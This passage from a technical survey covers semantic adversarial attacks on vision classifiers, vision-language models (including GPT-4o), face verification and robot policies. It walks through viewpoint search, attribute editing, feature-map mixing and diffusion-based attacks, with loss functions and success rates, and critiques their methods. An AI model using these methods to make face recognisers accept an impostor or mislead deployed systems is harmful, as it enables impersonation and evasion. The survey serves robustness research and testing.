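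over distributions p, where E is the average over viewpoints drawn from p. H is the entropy of p, which grows as the distribution spreads out. With λ = 0, the best distribution would shrink to a single point. The entropy term keeps it wide, so that small errors in placing the camera matter less. It also makes rendering flaws less of a problem, because a flaw is unlikely to mislead the classifier across many viewpoints.

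Dong and colleagues couldn't compute gradients through the radiance field, because a single 400 × 400 image would have needed more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory. Their method instead renders 50 viewpoints drawn from the current distribution, moves the distribution towards those with a higher loss, and repeats this 100 times, for a total of 5,000 renders per object. Training the radiance field took about 6.5 hours per object on one graphics card, and the search took another 4.5.

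The experiment used 100 synthetic objects from ImageNet classes. Yaw was unrestricted, pitch was limited to a 140-degree range, and roll was limited to 30 degrees either way. The table shows the share of images each classifier misclassified.

| Viewpoints | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Those used to train the radiance fields | 19.28% | 20.72% |
| Random, within the limits | 53.98% | 47.52% |
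| Drawn from the distribution that ViewFool found | 88.79% | 82.14% |
| Centre of that distribution | 98% | 92% |
| The same viewpoint, rendered from the original 3D model | 91% | 88% |

The last two rows show that radiance-field artefacts have a modest effect here. The entropy term seems to help, since without it the ViT's error rate fell from 91% on the radiance-field images to 77% on the original models. These comparisons use 100 objects, so each percentage point is one object, and Dong and colleagues ran each search only once.

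Narrower limits weakened the attack, but it remained effective. With rotations only and a quarter of the original range for each angle, ResNet-50 failed on 79% of objects, compared with 96% with the full range. Much of the error may not require turning the object in depth. When the search could use only roll, shifts and zoom, from one fixed view of each object, the error rate was 85%. Dong and colleagues don't report the error rate at that starting view, so it is unclear how much of the 85% the transformations caused.

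The bad viewpoints found on ResNet-50 also fooled nine other classifiers on 60% to 90% of images. Dong and colleagues turned them into a test set, ImageNet-V, with 100 views of each object. Most of the 40 classifiers they tried were right on 70% to 80% of ordinary views, but none exceeded 50% on ImageNet-V. Neither training against pixel noise nor two standard methods of data augmentation led to good results on this set.

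For a physical test, they photographed eight objects with a phone, built radiance fields from the photographs, and then filmed each object from around the viewpoint the search had found. ResNet-50 misclassified between 81% and 100% of the video frames for seven objects and none for the eighth, an orange. The result for the orange is consistent with those for soccer balls, since round objects look similar from most angles.

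Their claim that people can easily recognise the objects rests on their own judgement, not on a study with raters. The labels are also a problem, since the classifier labelled one frame of a keyboard "space bar", a separate ImageNet class, and this counted as an error even though a keyboard has a space bar.

### Vision-language models

*AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests vision-language models, which take images together with text, using a single photograph of each object. The method, AdvDreamer, cuts out the object, fills in the background behind it, estimates the object's 3D shape with a reconstruction network, turns it and blends it back into the scene. It then searches over distributions of poses in 15 rounds, which takes about 0.28 hours per photograph on one graphics card. Another network scores how natural each image looks, to steer the search away from distorted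 images.

The researchers used 300 photographs for each dataset. The table gives accuracy on the original photographs, on ten random poses per photograph and at the centre of the worst distribution found. OpenCLIP and BLIP-2 classified the objects, and LLaVA and GPT-4o answered questions about the pictures.

| Model | Original | Random poses | Worst distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 98.0% | 62.6% | 18.0% |
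| BLIP-2 ViT-G/14 | 81.0% | 55.7% | 15.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 68.6% | 56.3% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 56.3% | 50.3% |

Random poses account for 19 of the 25 points that GPT-4o lost. The search added little, perhaps because it ran on a CLIP model and its images then had to transfer to GPT-4o. Some of the loss under random poses may come from the image processing, since these comparisons don't include a control that puts each object through the same reconstruction without turning it.

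There is good reason to suspect that artefacts in the generated images cause some of the failures. Even with the naturalness score in the search, GPT-4o rated the images at about 2.5 for realism and for physical plausibility, apparently on a five-point scale. When Ruan and colleagues filmed 12 real objects in the poses that AdvDreamer had found, OpenCLIP classified 51.3% of the frames correctly, compared with none of the generated images and all of the ordinary photographs of the same objects. They attribute the gap to differences in the data and in the camera settings. The poses are clearly hard to classify even with real objects, but the generated images overstated the failure rate by a factor of about two.

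Ruan and colleagues also collected 215 generated and photographed images in a benchmark called MM3DTBench. Most of the 13 models they tested scored below 50%, and Claude 3 scored 30.0%. These scores don't estimate everyday accuracy, because the images were chosen to be hard. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are also a poor guide to how the commercial models of 2026 would do.

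### Training on more viewpoints

If rare poses are the problem, adding them to the training data should help, and the evidence mostly supports this. Alcorn and colleagues searched the roughly 1,300 training photographs of an object's class for poses similar to those that fooled the classifier, and found none.

Their attempt to fix this failed on new objects. They trained an AlexNet on ImageNet plus 1,300 misclassified renders of each of the 30 objects. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but it was still 89.2% on seven other objects from the same classes. The renders had little variety, with only one object per class. The network could also have used the grey background to tell renders from photographs, and then needed only enough detail to tell the 30 objects apart.

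Later work trained on more objects and searched for bad viewpoints during training. ViewFool was too slow for this, because at 4.5 hours per object, a single search over 1,000 objects would take 4,500 hours. *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) adds that a single bell-shaped distribution cannot cover several separate regions of bad viewpoints, and that a classifier trained this way overfits to the attack used in training. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, therefore learn a mixture of distributions for each object and train the classifier on views drawn from it. They report significant gains for several classifiers. The method was still slow, taking around 400 hours on a graphics processor for a ResNet-50 and 1,000 objects.

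That figure comes from *Omniview-Tuning* by Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024), who wanted a method for CLIP-type models that needed less computation. They assembled 4.6 million captioned images of roughly 100,000 objects from renderings of 3D models and videos of real objects. A vision-language model wrote the captions, but it gave different categories to different views of the same object, so they included the correct category in its instructions. During training, they find the views whose internal representations are furthest from those of the object's other views, and move those representations closer to the others. They update only small modules added to the network.

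On benchmarks with unusual viewpoints, accuracy rose by an average of 9.6 points for CLIP ViT-B/32, 10.2 for ViT-B/16 and 8.9 for ViT-L/14. On benchmarks with other changes, such as sketches, it fell by 2.6, 1.4 and 0.2 points. The gains outweigh the losses, especially for the largest model. But the gains were measured on fixed sets of images, and a new search against the tuned model could find other viewpoints that fool it. The rendered training views also came only from the upper hemisphere, so they don't include objects seen from below.

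### Robot policies and moved cameras

Viewpoint robustness has become a practical problem in robotics. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) reports that a 15-degree camera shift cut the success rate of π0, a model of this kind, to 6.3% when it had been trained from a single viewpoint. This was one fixed shift, not the worst one found by a search. The result is less surprising because training from one viewpoint gives a model little chance to learn how a camera shift changes the image. It still matters in practice because many robots have a fixed camera that someone can knock out of position.

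A classifier should give a bus the same label whether the bus turns or the camera moves around it. But a robot reaching for a cup must change its movement if the handle has turned, and not if only the camera has moved. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) therefore defines view robustness as giving the same distribution of actions for the same physical scene, wherever the camera is within its expected range. This works only if the model expresses movements relative to the robot's base. If it expresses them relative to the camera, the correct values change whenever the camera moves.

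Geometry explains why a small camera shift can do so much harm. Suppose a model has learned to convert directions in the picture into movements for one camera position. If the camera swings 15 degrees around the table and the model makes no correction, a 30-centimetre reach ends about 8 centimetres from its target. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* uses a model that separately predicts the movement as seen from the camera and estimates where the camera is relative to the robot, then combines the two by a fixed calculation.

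Another approach trains the model to give the same answer from different cameras. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) points out that internal representations can match across views while the actions still differ. Its method therefore compares the actions themselves, after attempts to align the representations brought no reliable gain. Likewise, using Omniview-Tuning to make a vision encoder steadier across viewpoints doesn't guarantee steadier behaviour in a robot built on it.

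Both approaches depend on data or measurements that can be hard to get. *VersaCamVLA* (2026) notes that recording demonstrations from many camera positions is expensive, and that computer-generated views are limited by how faithful they are. Its model needs no extra demonstrations, but the operator has to supply the camera's exact position and optical properties, which become wrong if someone bumps the camera.

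## Editing named attributes such as hair colour or glasses

A semantic attack on an attribute such as hair colour needs a generative model that can change that attribute without altering the rest of the image. No generator does this perfectly, and the most successful attacks seem to depend less on the named attribute than on thousands of other adjustable values inside the generator.

### How a generator separates an attribute from the face

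An attribute-conditioned generator G takes an image x and a list of attribute values a, and returns an edited image G(x, a). It usually consists of an encoder, which compresses the image into a set of numbers called the latent code, and a decoder, which turns the code and the attribute values back into an image. Ideally, the code holds everything that should stay fixed, such as the shape of the face and the background, while the attribute values control the rest.

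Training has to enforce this division. If it only rewarded the generator for reproducing its input, the encoder could store the glasses in the latent code, and the decoder could ignore the attribute values. Changing "glasses" from 0 to 1 would then leave the image unchanged.

*Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) uses two generators that differ in how they make the edited image follow the requested attribute value. In a Fader Network, a second network is trained to predict the attribute from the latent code, and the encoder is trained to prevent this. Once the code no longer reveals whether the person wears glasses, the decoder has to rely on the attribute value. AttGAN drops this requirement, which its designers consider too strict. Its generator is instead trained to produce edited images in which a classifier detects the requested attribute, and to reproduce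 the original image when given the original attribute values.

Training labels for attributes such as glasses are binary, but the generator accepts any number in their place. An attacker can therefore vary the strength of the edit continuously and use gradients to adjust it.

### Searching over attribute values

The attack by Joshi and colleagues needs white-box access to the classifier. Let f(x̃)ₜ be the classifier's score for label t on the edited image x̃ = G(x, a), and let i be the original label. The attacker changes a to minimise

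max( 0, f(x̃)ᵢ − max over t ≠ i of f(x̃)ₜ ).

(The published formula has the two scores the other way round, which would make the loss zero before the attack had begun.) The search repeats these steps:

1. Generate the edited image from the current attribute values.
2. Run the classifier and compute the loss.
3. Work backwards through the classifier and then through the generator, to find how the loss reacts to each attribute value.
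4. Adjust the attribute values, and stop if the label has changed.

The weights of both networks stay fixed, so the attacker has only one free value per attribute.

Joshi and colleagues attacked a classifier that labels faces as male or female. They trained it on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with attribute labels. They report its normal accuracy as 99.7% in the main text and 95.6% in the appendix. The table shows its accuracy on 500 test images after the optimised attack and after a worst-of-10 search that drew attribute values at random.

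| Generator | Attributes | Optimised | Worst-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fader, one attribute | Glasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| | Age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| | Nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Fader, three attributes | Glasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3.0% | 89.0% |
| | Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1.0% | 81.0% |
| | Glasses, age, smiling | 3.0% | 87.0% |
| Three Fader Networks in a row | Glasses, age, nose shape | 18.0% | 55.6% |
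| | Age, nose shape, eye shape | 20.0% | 93.0% |
| AttGAN, five attributes | Glasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| AttGAN, six attributes | The same five and eyebrows | 39.4% | 40.4% |

With Fader Networks, the optimiser was a far stronger attack than ten random tries. Editing more attributes also strengthened the attack when a single network controlled all of them. Editing glasses alone left the classifier with 52% accuracy, while editing glasses, chubbiness and pale skin together left it with 3%.

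The AttGAN results contradict both patterns. With five attributes, the optimiser reduced accuracy to 70.4%, while ten random tries reduced it to 32.8%, so a tester who ran only the optimiser would have reported more than twice the true robust accuracy. Joshi and colleagues attribute the optimiser's fall from 70.4% to 39.4% to the addition of a sixth attribute, eyebrows. But an attacker with six attributes can leave the eyebrows alone and repeat any attack that works with five. If the 500 images were the same, robust accuracy with six attributes is therefore at most 32.8%, and both six-attribute searches missed errors. The fall in accuracy shows that the optimiser did better with six attributes, but it is little evidence that editing eyebrows made the attack stronger.

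The cause may be the same as for rotations, where gradient steps get stuck at poor local maxima of the loss, but this is a guess because Joshi and colleagues did not plot the loss over the attribute values. Trying random attribute values takes very little compute, so a tester should do this alongside running the optimiser and report the lower of the two accuracies.

Some of the strength of the Fader attacks may come from extreme attribute values. Joshi and colleagues let these values range from −3 to 3, although the training labels were only 0 and 1. At 3, the generator is extrapolating well beyond any "nose shape" value in its training data. They limited AttGAN's values to between −1 and 1, but the two generators use different scales, so the limits aren't directly comparable.

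A later test found a much smaller effect. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Deep Learning Models against Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Attack*, applied the method of Joshi and colleagues to another CelebA gender classifier, with smiling as the only attribute. Accuracy fell from 95.65% to 88.30%. Their own attack, which both adjusts the smile and adds faint pixel noise, reduced accuracy to 7.75%. Smiling may matter less to a gender classifier than nose shape does, so the two studies don't conflict. They show that the success of an attribute attack can depend heavily on the attribute and the generator.

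Joshi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for expecting few attributes to limit an attacker. They simplify the problem to two classes of points, scattered with standard deviation σ around the centres θ and −θ. A linear classifier with the weight vector w, of length 1, separates them. The attacker may move a point along k fixed directions, changing no coordinate by more than ε. The classifier's error rate β under attack then satisfies

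β ≤ exp( −(⟨w, θ⟩ − k · B · ε)² / (2σ²) ),

as long as the expression in the inner brackets isn't negative. Here ⟨w, θ⟩ measures how well the classifier separates the two centres, and B depends on the attack directions and on w. For fixed B, a larger k brings the bracket closer to zero and weakens the guarantee. The formula limits the damage from an attacker with few attributes, but doesn't prove that one with many will succeed. It also assumes that the attributes shift the image in straight lines, which a neural generator doesn't do.

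### Mixing feature maps in SemanticAdv

In *SemanticAdv*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) give the attacker much more freedom. They attack face verification, in which a network turns each photograph into a vector and accepts two photographs as the same person if their vectors are close enough. The attacker wants the system to accept a photograph x of one person as a match for a photograph x_tgt of another.

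The attacker first makes an ordinary edit with StarGAN, another attribute-conditioned generator. If c lists the photograph's real attributes and c_new is the same list with one attribute changed, such as black hair to blonde, the edited image is G(x, c_new). The attacker then looks for a mixture of the original and the edit that fools the verifier.

One way to mix them is to choose an attribute value in between:

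x* = G(x, c*), where c* = α · c + (1 − α) · c_new.

This has a single free number, α, between 0 and 1. The other way is to mix the feature maps, which are the grids of numbers that pass from the generator's encoder to its decoder:

x* = G_dec(f*), where f* = β ⊙ G_enc(x, c) + (1 − β) ⊙ G_enc(x, c_new).

The symbol ⊙ means that each number in the feature map gets its own mixing weight from the tensor β. Suppose the original image's feature map is (2, 0, 5) and the edited image's is (4, 1, 5). With β = (0.5, 1, 0.2), the mixture is (3, 0, 5). The first value is halfway between the original and the edit, the second comes entirely from the original, and the third is 5 whatever its weight because the two maps agree there. A single α would have moved the first two values the same fraction of the way towards the edit.

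The attack chooses β to minimise

max( κ, d(x*, x_tgt) ) + λ · Σ ‖β_p − β_q‖²,

where d is the distance between the verifier's vectors for the two photographs, κ is the distance at which the verifier accepts a match, and p and q run over neighbouring positions in the feature map. The second term makes the mixing weights vary smoothly across the image. Unlike the total variation penalty in stAdv, it squares the differences, so it favours gradual changes over sharp ones.

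Qiu and colleagues tested the attack on 1,280 people and 17 attributes. The table shows results against one verifier, a ResNet-101, with its threshold set so that it wrongly accepts one in 1,000 pairs of different people.

| Image | What the attacker can adjust | Accepted as the target person |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction with unchanged attributes | Nothing | 0.00% |
| Full edit | Which of 17 attributes to change | 0.08% |
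| Mixed attribute values | One number | 0.08% |
| Mixed feature maps, best layers | One number per feature value | 100.00% |

The 0.08% rate represents one success among 1,280 people. Three other verifiers accepted between 0.16% and 0.31% of the images with mixed attribute values, the same rates as for the full edits. Optimising the strength of the attribute therefore had no measurable benefit over applying the full edit. Since the threshold already accepts about 0.1% of strangers, these few successes may have little to do with hair colour or glasses.

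Feature mixing succeeded almost every time, most likely because it has so many free values. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the high-dimensional feature space gives the attack more freedom. This is clearest in their version for street scenes, where the feature map has 16 × 16 positions with 1,024 values each. With one mixing weight per value, the attack has 262,144 weights, more than the 196,608 pixel values in the 256 × 256 colour image. The named attribute only sets the endpoints between which each weight can move.

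Small, carefully chosen changes inside the generator fooled the face verifier, and these changes resembled an edit of hair colour. A full change of hair colour almost never fooled it, so it is misleading to summarise the result as "changing someone's hair colour fools face recognition".

The attribute edit still limits SemanticAdv's visible changes mostly to the parts of the face related to the attribute, while Carlini and Wagner's attack spreads its noise over the whole picture. Qiu and colleagues also tested images made by completing the edit first and then adding Carlini and Wagner's noise. These fooled a second verifier in 3.5% of cases, compared with 10.8% for SemanticAdv, so feature mixing has an effect that adding noise to an edited image does not reproduce. SemanticAdv images also fooled commercial face-verification services more often than the pixel-wise attacks did.

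The results don't show that attribute edits are harmless in general. Getting a verifier to accept one particular stranger is much harder than changing a two-way gender label, as Joshi and colleagues did. They also allowed more extreme values, whereas α is limited to strengths between the original and the full edit.

### Differences between attributes, and the human study

At the looser threshold, the attack succeeded with all 17 attributes for between 92% and 99.8% of people, depending on the verifier. The attributes differed more at a stricter threshold, which allowed one false match in 10,000. At that threshold, "mouth slightly open" and "arched eyebrows" succeeded in less than half of cases, while pale skin and glasses succeeded more often.

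Qiu and colleagues conclude that the verifiers are more robust to changes in local shape than to changes in colour. The attack could also produce this pattern. Pale skin affects the whole face, so the mixing weights can probably alter much more of the image than they can with an edit to the mouth. To separate the two explanations, one could compare edits that change equally large areas, or compare attributes at full strength without feature mixing. The second comparison is impossible on these verifiers because full edits almost never succeeded.

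The threshold also affects how often the images fool other models. As in stAdv, passing the threshold by a wider margin does not lower the loss, so the finished image only just passes. Images made for the stricter threshold fooled other verifiers in 62% to 89% of cases when those verifiers used the looser threshold, but in at most 0.5% when they used the stricter one.

Qiu and colleagues collected 2,620 judgements from 77 online participants, who saw an original photograph and an attacked one for two seconds and chose which looked more reasonable. Participants chose the attacked image over the original in 39.14% of trials for SemanticAdv and 30.27% for Carlini and Wagner's attack, each plus or minus about two points. Under the same assumption about guessing as for stAdv, they recognised the attacked image in about 22% of trials for SemanticAdv and about 39% for Carlini and Wagner's.

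Participants chose the SemanticAdv image in 39.14% of trials with the strongest attacks. Qiu and colleagues describe this as close to random guessing (50%), which understates the 11-point gap. With weaker attacks, made for the threshold of one false match in 1,000, participants chose the SemanticAdv image in 45.42% of trials.

The comparison supports the claim that SemanticAdv images look more natural than those from one pixel-wise attack at high strength. But the study did not test whether the attacked photograph still showed the same person, which determines the correct answer in face verification.

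### Colour and texture edits

An attacker can also change colours or textures without a model of facial attributes. Some attacks recolour only the parts of a picture that would look natural in many colours, such as a wall but not a person's skin. Others replace the texture of an object. These edits can change pixel values greatly without moving any object. For example, turning a white wall blue lowers two of the three colour values at each of its pixels by as much as 1, the largest change possible.

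In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested how well people notice such changes. They collected over 34,000 ratings from 346 people on real ImageNet photographs and on images from six attacks, three based on colour and three on diffusion models. They first screened participants for colour blindness, which would have made the colour attacks seem harder to spot. They counted an attack as imperceptible if the average rating for visible modification differed by no more than 0.2 points between its images and real photographs. None of the six attacks met this standard.

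Fazlija and colleagues use a definition that requires people to still give the image its original label and not notice the modification, so images that fail this test can still be adversarial examples in the looser sense used here. Their result is a reason to be wary of papers that claim invisibility on the basis of automatic image-quality scores. They also found that GPT-4o consistently flagged the images from four of the six attacks. A vision-language model could therefore filter out obvious failures before a human study, but cannot replace one.

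### Diffusion models and flow matching

Newer attacks mostly use diffusion models, which produce an image by starting from noise and removing a little of it at each step. At every step, the attacker also changes the image slightly to move it towards one that the target model misclassifies.

The diffusion model also needs guidance on what to draw. According to *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025), the attack AdvDiff takes a class as input and uses classifier guidance, in which a classifier's gradient steers each step. VENOM and SD-NAE use classifier-free guidance, in which the model estimates the noise with and without the instruction, then amplifies the difference. In both cases, the class or instruction describes the whole picture, so the attacker has less control over a single attribute than with a Fader Network.

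*RedPhys* (2026), a platform for testing models that act in the physical world, includes the attack AdvDiffVLM. At each of 200 steps, the attack replaces the noise estimate e with

e − 35 · clip(g, ±0.0025),

where g is a weighted average of gradients from four CLIP models. These gradients show how to make the image resemble a chosen target in the models' internal representations. The clipping limits the push to 35 × 0.0025 = 0.0875 per latent value at each step. There is no limit on how far the finished pixels may end up from the original.

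The same platform includes AdvEDM, which makes a model detect something that isn't in the picture or miss something that is. *RedPhys* lists it as semantic editing, but AdvEDM changes each pixel value by at most 16/255, so this report classes it as a pixel-wise attack with a semantic goal.

*Adv-TGD* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) attacks face recognition by adapting the image generator Stable Diffusion to each pair of source and target faces. In each of 65 rounds, it adds noise to the source photograph in latent form, uses the generator to remove it, and pastes the result back inside a mask over the face. It then adjusts a small set of extra weights so that several face recognisers score the result as closer to the target person and further from the original. In black-box tests, four recognisers accepted the finished images as the target person in 85.90% of cases on average, 6.25 percentage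 points more than for an earlier text-guided attack and about 16 points more than for a noise-based one.

Ahmadieh and Karimian's "text-guided" attack uses text only late and lightly, to keep features such as hair and accessories consistent. They state that the text isn't the main driver of the change in identity. As in SemanticAdv, this change seems to come mostly from a large number of hidden values. The images have an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 28.18 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel change of roughly 4% of the full range. That is more than the usual pixel-wise limit of 8/255, or about 3%, allows at any pixel.

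*AdvFM*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, uses flow matching instead of diffusion. A flow-matching model learns a velocity, the rate at which each pixel's value should change as an image develops from noise at time t = 0 to a finished picture at t = 1. This velocity changes pixel values without moving pixels, so it is unrelated to the flow fields of spatial attacks.

At time t, the model can predict the finished picture by following the current velocity v to the end:

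x₁ = xₜ + (1 − t) · v.

The attacker computes a change δ to this prediction that would mislead the classifier, then adds δ / (1 − t) to the velocity. Over a step of length Δt, this changes the image by δ · Δt / (1 − t). With Δt = 0.1, the step adds a fifth of δ to the image at t = 0.5 and half of δ at t = 0.8. To choose δ, the attacker averages the loss on the current prediction and the loss on the prediction one step ahead.

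*AdvFM* reports that images made to fool a ResNet-34 attribute classifier on CelebA fooled it 99.69% of the time and fooled seven other classifiers 73.57% of the time on average. DiffAttack, the best diffusion attack in the comparison, averaged 49.08% on those seven. With the other three source models, *AdvFM* reports averages of about 60%, between 3 and 9 points above the best competitor. The theory is less convincing, because one part of the argument requires Δt to be larger than 1 − t and another requires it to be smaller.

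AdvFM uses a generator to shape noise rather than to edit a named attribute, so it is closer to a pixel-wise attack. Its CIFAR-10 images differ from the originals by about 1.3% of the pixel range on average, judging by their signal-to-noise ratio of 37.58 decibels. Its results on CelebA show that attribute classifiers are easy to fool, but they don't show that a classifier can be fooled by editing hair or glasses.

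### What goes wrong with generated edits

Editing one attribute tends to change others. If most people with glasses in the training photographs are older men, a generator that adds glasses may also make the face look older or more masculine. If a gender classifier then predicts "male", the cause may be the more masculine face rather than the glasses. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that facial attributes cannot be fully separated, and found Fader Networks with several attributes hard to train for this reason. Chaining three single-attribute networks avoided that problem but made the images blurrier, because each network loses some detail and passes its errors on to the next.

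A generator doesn't reproduce its input exactly even without an edit, and this reconstruction error may cause the classifier to fail. Qiu and colleagues reduced the error by first searching for an input x′ whose reconstruction G(x′, c) matches the original photograph, then attacking from there. They also tested reconstructions with unchanged attributes, which fooled the verifiers in at most 0.23% of cases, so reconstruction error cannot explain SemanticAdv's success. The AttGAN results of Joshi and colleagues lack such a check, and some of the errors behind the 32.8% could come from the generator alone. Testers should always run the model on unedited reconstructions and report the result beside the attack's.

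The edit can also change the correct answer. Joshi and colleagues attacked a gender classifier with edits that included moustaches and eyebrows, but did not ask people whether they would still give the faces the same label. The risk is greater in face verification, because the attack makes the verifier score a photograph as more similar to another person's face. If people would also identify the result as the target person, the verifier has not made an error in the sense used here. Adv-TGD makes this more likely, since its text prompt describes the target's hairstyle, facial structure and accessories. Researchers can check for this by showing raters the attacked photograph with a different, unaltered photograph of the source person and another of the target, and asking which person the attacked photograph shows.

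Finally, the test covers only what the generator can draw. The AttGAN model that Joshi and colleagues used has 13 adjustable attributes, and a classifier that withstands all of them could still fail on a face mask or a headscarf. Generators also draw some people better than others. Ahmadieh and Karimian note that make-up attacks inherit demographic bias from their training data, and that text-guided attacks built on an older face generator have limited cultural diversity. For people the generator draws badly, a low attack success rate could mean either that the classifier is robust or that the edits were poor, so the tester has to look at the images to find out which.

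## Comparing the three kinds of attack

Qiu and colleagues presented SemanticAdv partly as a way to fill a gap in earlier attacks. They wrote that rotations and smooth warps avoid pixel-wise limits, but that such a transformation "does not consider semantic information". Their experiments don't test this claim, because they compare SemanticAdv only with pixel-wise attacks. Whether the claim is right depends on the meaning of "semantic", which researchers use in at least three ways.

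### Three meanings of "semantic"

Some researchers call a change semantic, or semantics-preserving, if the picture still shows the same thing afterwards. Li and colleagues apply the term in this sense to spatial warps and colour shifts. Liang and Pun (2026), in *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks*, also say that spatial transformations leave an image's semantics unchanged. Some papers that prove robustness call rotation a semantic transformation. In this label-preserving sense, the claim by Qiu and colleagues is wrong for most rotations and small warps. But faint pixel noise also preserves the label, so this sense doesn't separate the three kinds of attack.

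For Qiu and colleagues, an attack is semantic if its controls correspond to named attributes, which are visible properties that people have words for, such as black or blonde hair. A flow field doesn't qualify because it controls how each pixel moves, for example 0.3 pixels to the left, and people don't have names for these individual shifts.

An attack can also be semantic in the sense that the changes it allows depend on what the picture shows. SSTA fits this definition because it confines its warp to the main object, and so do attacks that recolour walls but leave skin alone. A 30-degree rotation limit does not, since it is the same for a dog and a bus, and stAdv likewise applies the same smoothness penalty to both.

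| Attack | Keeps the label | Has named controls | Limits depend on content |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, PGD, Carlini and Wagner | Usually, at small limits | No | No |
| Rotation and shift | Usually, but not for a 6 or an arrow | Yes: tilt and position | No |
| stAdv, ADef | Usually, if the warp is small | No | No |
| SSTA | Usually | No | Yes |
| Turning the object in depth | If people recognise the view | Yes | Partly, through the 3D model |
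| Attribute edits | Uncertain | Yes | Yes, through the generator |
| SemanticAdv | Uncertain | Only for the full edit | Yes, through the generator |

Pose is a difficult case if "semantic" means editing a named attribute. "Upside down" and "seen from above" are as easy to name as "blonde", and a rotation's single parameter is the tilt. By Qiu and colleagues' definition, an attack that varies only tilt or viewpoint therefore edits a named attribute. Conversely, a flow field could produce much of the edit for "mouth slightly open", one of their 17 attributes, by moving the lips.

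Optimised flows complicate the content-based sense. In the mountain-bike photograph that Xiao and colleagues attacked, stAdv moved mainly the bike, although the search had no information about where the bike was. The search follows the classifier's gradient, so the warp it finds depends on the content even though the allowed set of warps does not. Xiao and colleagues also mapped which regions contributed most to the classifier's answer. In the original photograph it was the bicycle, but in the warped copies, which the classifier labelled goldfish, dog and cat, the regions varied with the target. A person still sees a bicycle in every copy, so these maps show what the classifier responds to, not what the picture means.

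Qiu and colleagues correctly note that the limits on rotations and stAdv do not depend on image content, and that a flow field has no named controls. But they are wrong if they mean that warps are made without regard to the label, or that no spatial attack varies a property people can name.

Whether a transformation preserves the label also depends on the task. Liang and Pun point out that a class label such as "street" stays the same when the picture moves, but object detection and segmentation labels have to move with it. Suppose the labelled box around a car is 80 pixels wide, and the tester shifts the picture 30 pixels to the right but forgets to shift the box. A perfect detection then overlaps the old box by 50 pixels out of a combined width of 110, or 45%. Many detection tests require 50%, so they would count the correct detection as an error.

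Researchers use the word "semantic" loosely, as a survey by Li and colleagues shows. Li and colleagues write that spatial attacks usually limit their changes with a "semantic loss", but the measures they list for these attacks include total variation, ℓ2 and Wasserstein distance, none of which identifies what is in the picture. They also give the name SemanticAdv to a 2018 attack that shifts colours, and list the attack by Qiu and colleagues as SemAdv. Readers should check what the attacker can change in a "semantic" attack before comparing results.

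### All three kinds on one face classifier

Joshi and colleagues ran all three kinds of attack on the classifier that labels CelebA faces as male or female. The table shows its accuracy on 500 images after each attack.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, ℓ∞ version | 0.0% |
| Attribute edit, several attributes | 1.0% |
| Attribute edit, one attribute | 14.0% |
| PGD | 26.2% |
| Rotation and translation | 41.0% |
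| FGSM | 91.6% |

These results do not give a general ranking of the attacks, mainly because the limits were so unequal. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, and the pixel-wise attacks could change each value by up to 1.74, the largest change that the multi-attribute edits had made. That is 87% of the full range, or about 28 times the usual limit of 8/255. A limit of 1 is enough to turn every photograph into the same flat grey. At 1.74, an attacker could replace a photograph of a man with a blend of 87% of any woman's photograph and 13% of the original. True robust accuracy at this limit is therefore almost certainly close to zero. The result for Carlini and Wagner's attack is consistent with that, while the figures for PGD and FGSM mostly reflect how badly those searches did. FGSM takes a single step, and the gradient at the original image gives little information about an image so far away.

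Joshi and colleagues intended the shared limit to make the comparison fair. But an attribute edit changes a few pixels a lot, such as those where glasses frames appear, and an ℓ∞ limit set by those pixels lets a noise attack change every pixel by as much.

Each attribute row also shows the best of three versions of the attack, whereas the other methods have one result each. Rotation and translation would have looked stronger than attribute edits if the table had used the glasses edit or the five-attribute AttGAN edit instead.

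The limits on the spatial attack are unclear because Joshi and colleagues used the default settings of Engstrom and colleagues, which differ between datasets. On a face image 256 pixels wide, the shift limit would be about 1% of the width with the CIFAR-10 setting and 9% with the ImageNet setting. The classifier had trained on central crops, with mirroring as the only augmentation, so it may have been unusually sensitive to tilted faces.

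The classification task also affects how easily an attack succeeds. An attacker facing 1,000 labels can pick the nearest of 999 wrong answers, while one facing two labels has only one wrong answer to aim for. Results also varied between two-label classifiers of the same design. Editing the nose reduced accuracy to 14% on the first classifier but 48% on a second, which judged age. Adding glasses reduced accuracy to 52% on the first and 70% on the second.

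The small sample is a lesser problem. With 500 images, each accuracy is uncertain by at most about four points, so chance doesn't explain the gaps between 14%, 26.2% and 41%, but the gap between 0% and 1% is only five images.

In a more controlled experiment, Joshi and colleagues compared two kinds of attack with the same number of adjustable values. They made 500 artificial samples by adding noise to ten small MNIST digits and trained a network to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. One attack could add any mixture of k fixed patterns to a sample. The other could only strengthen or weaken the k patterns already in the sample, which loosely imitates a generator with k controls. Both did more damage as k grew, and the additive attack did more at every k, likely because rescaling cannot introduce a pattern the sample lacks. Pixel-wise attacks may therefore be strong partly because they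 can add patterns freely, and not only because they can change many values. However, this is a toy problem, and real generators can add material such as a moustache.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that having to keep edits natural makes the attacker's task harder. They show edited faces with severe artefacts that the classifier still labels correctly, so visible damage alone is not enough to fool it.

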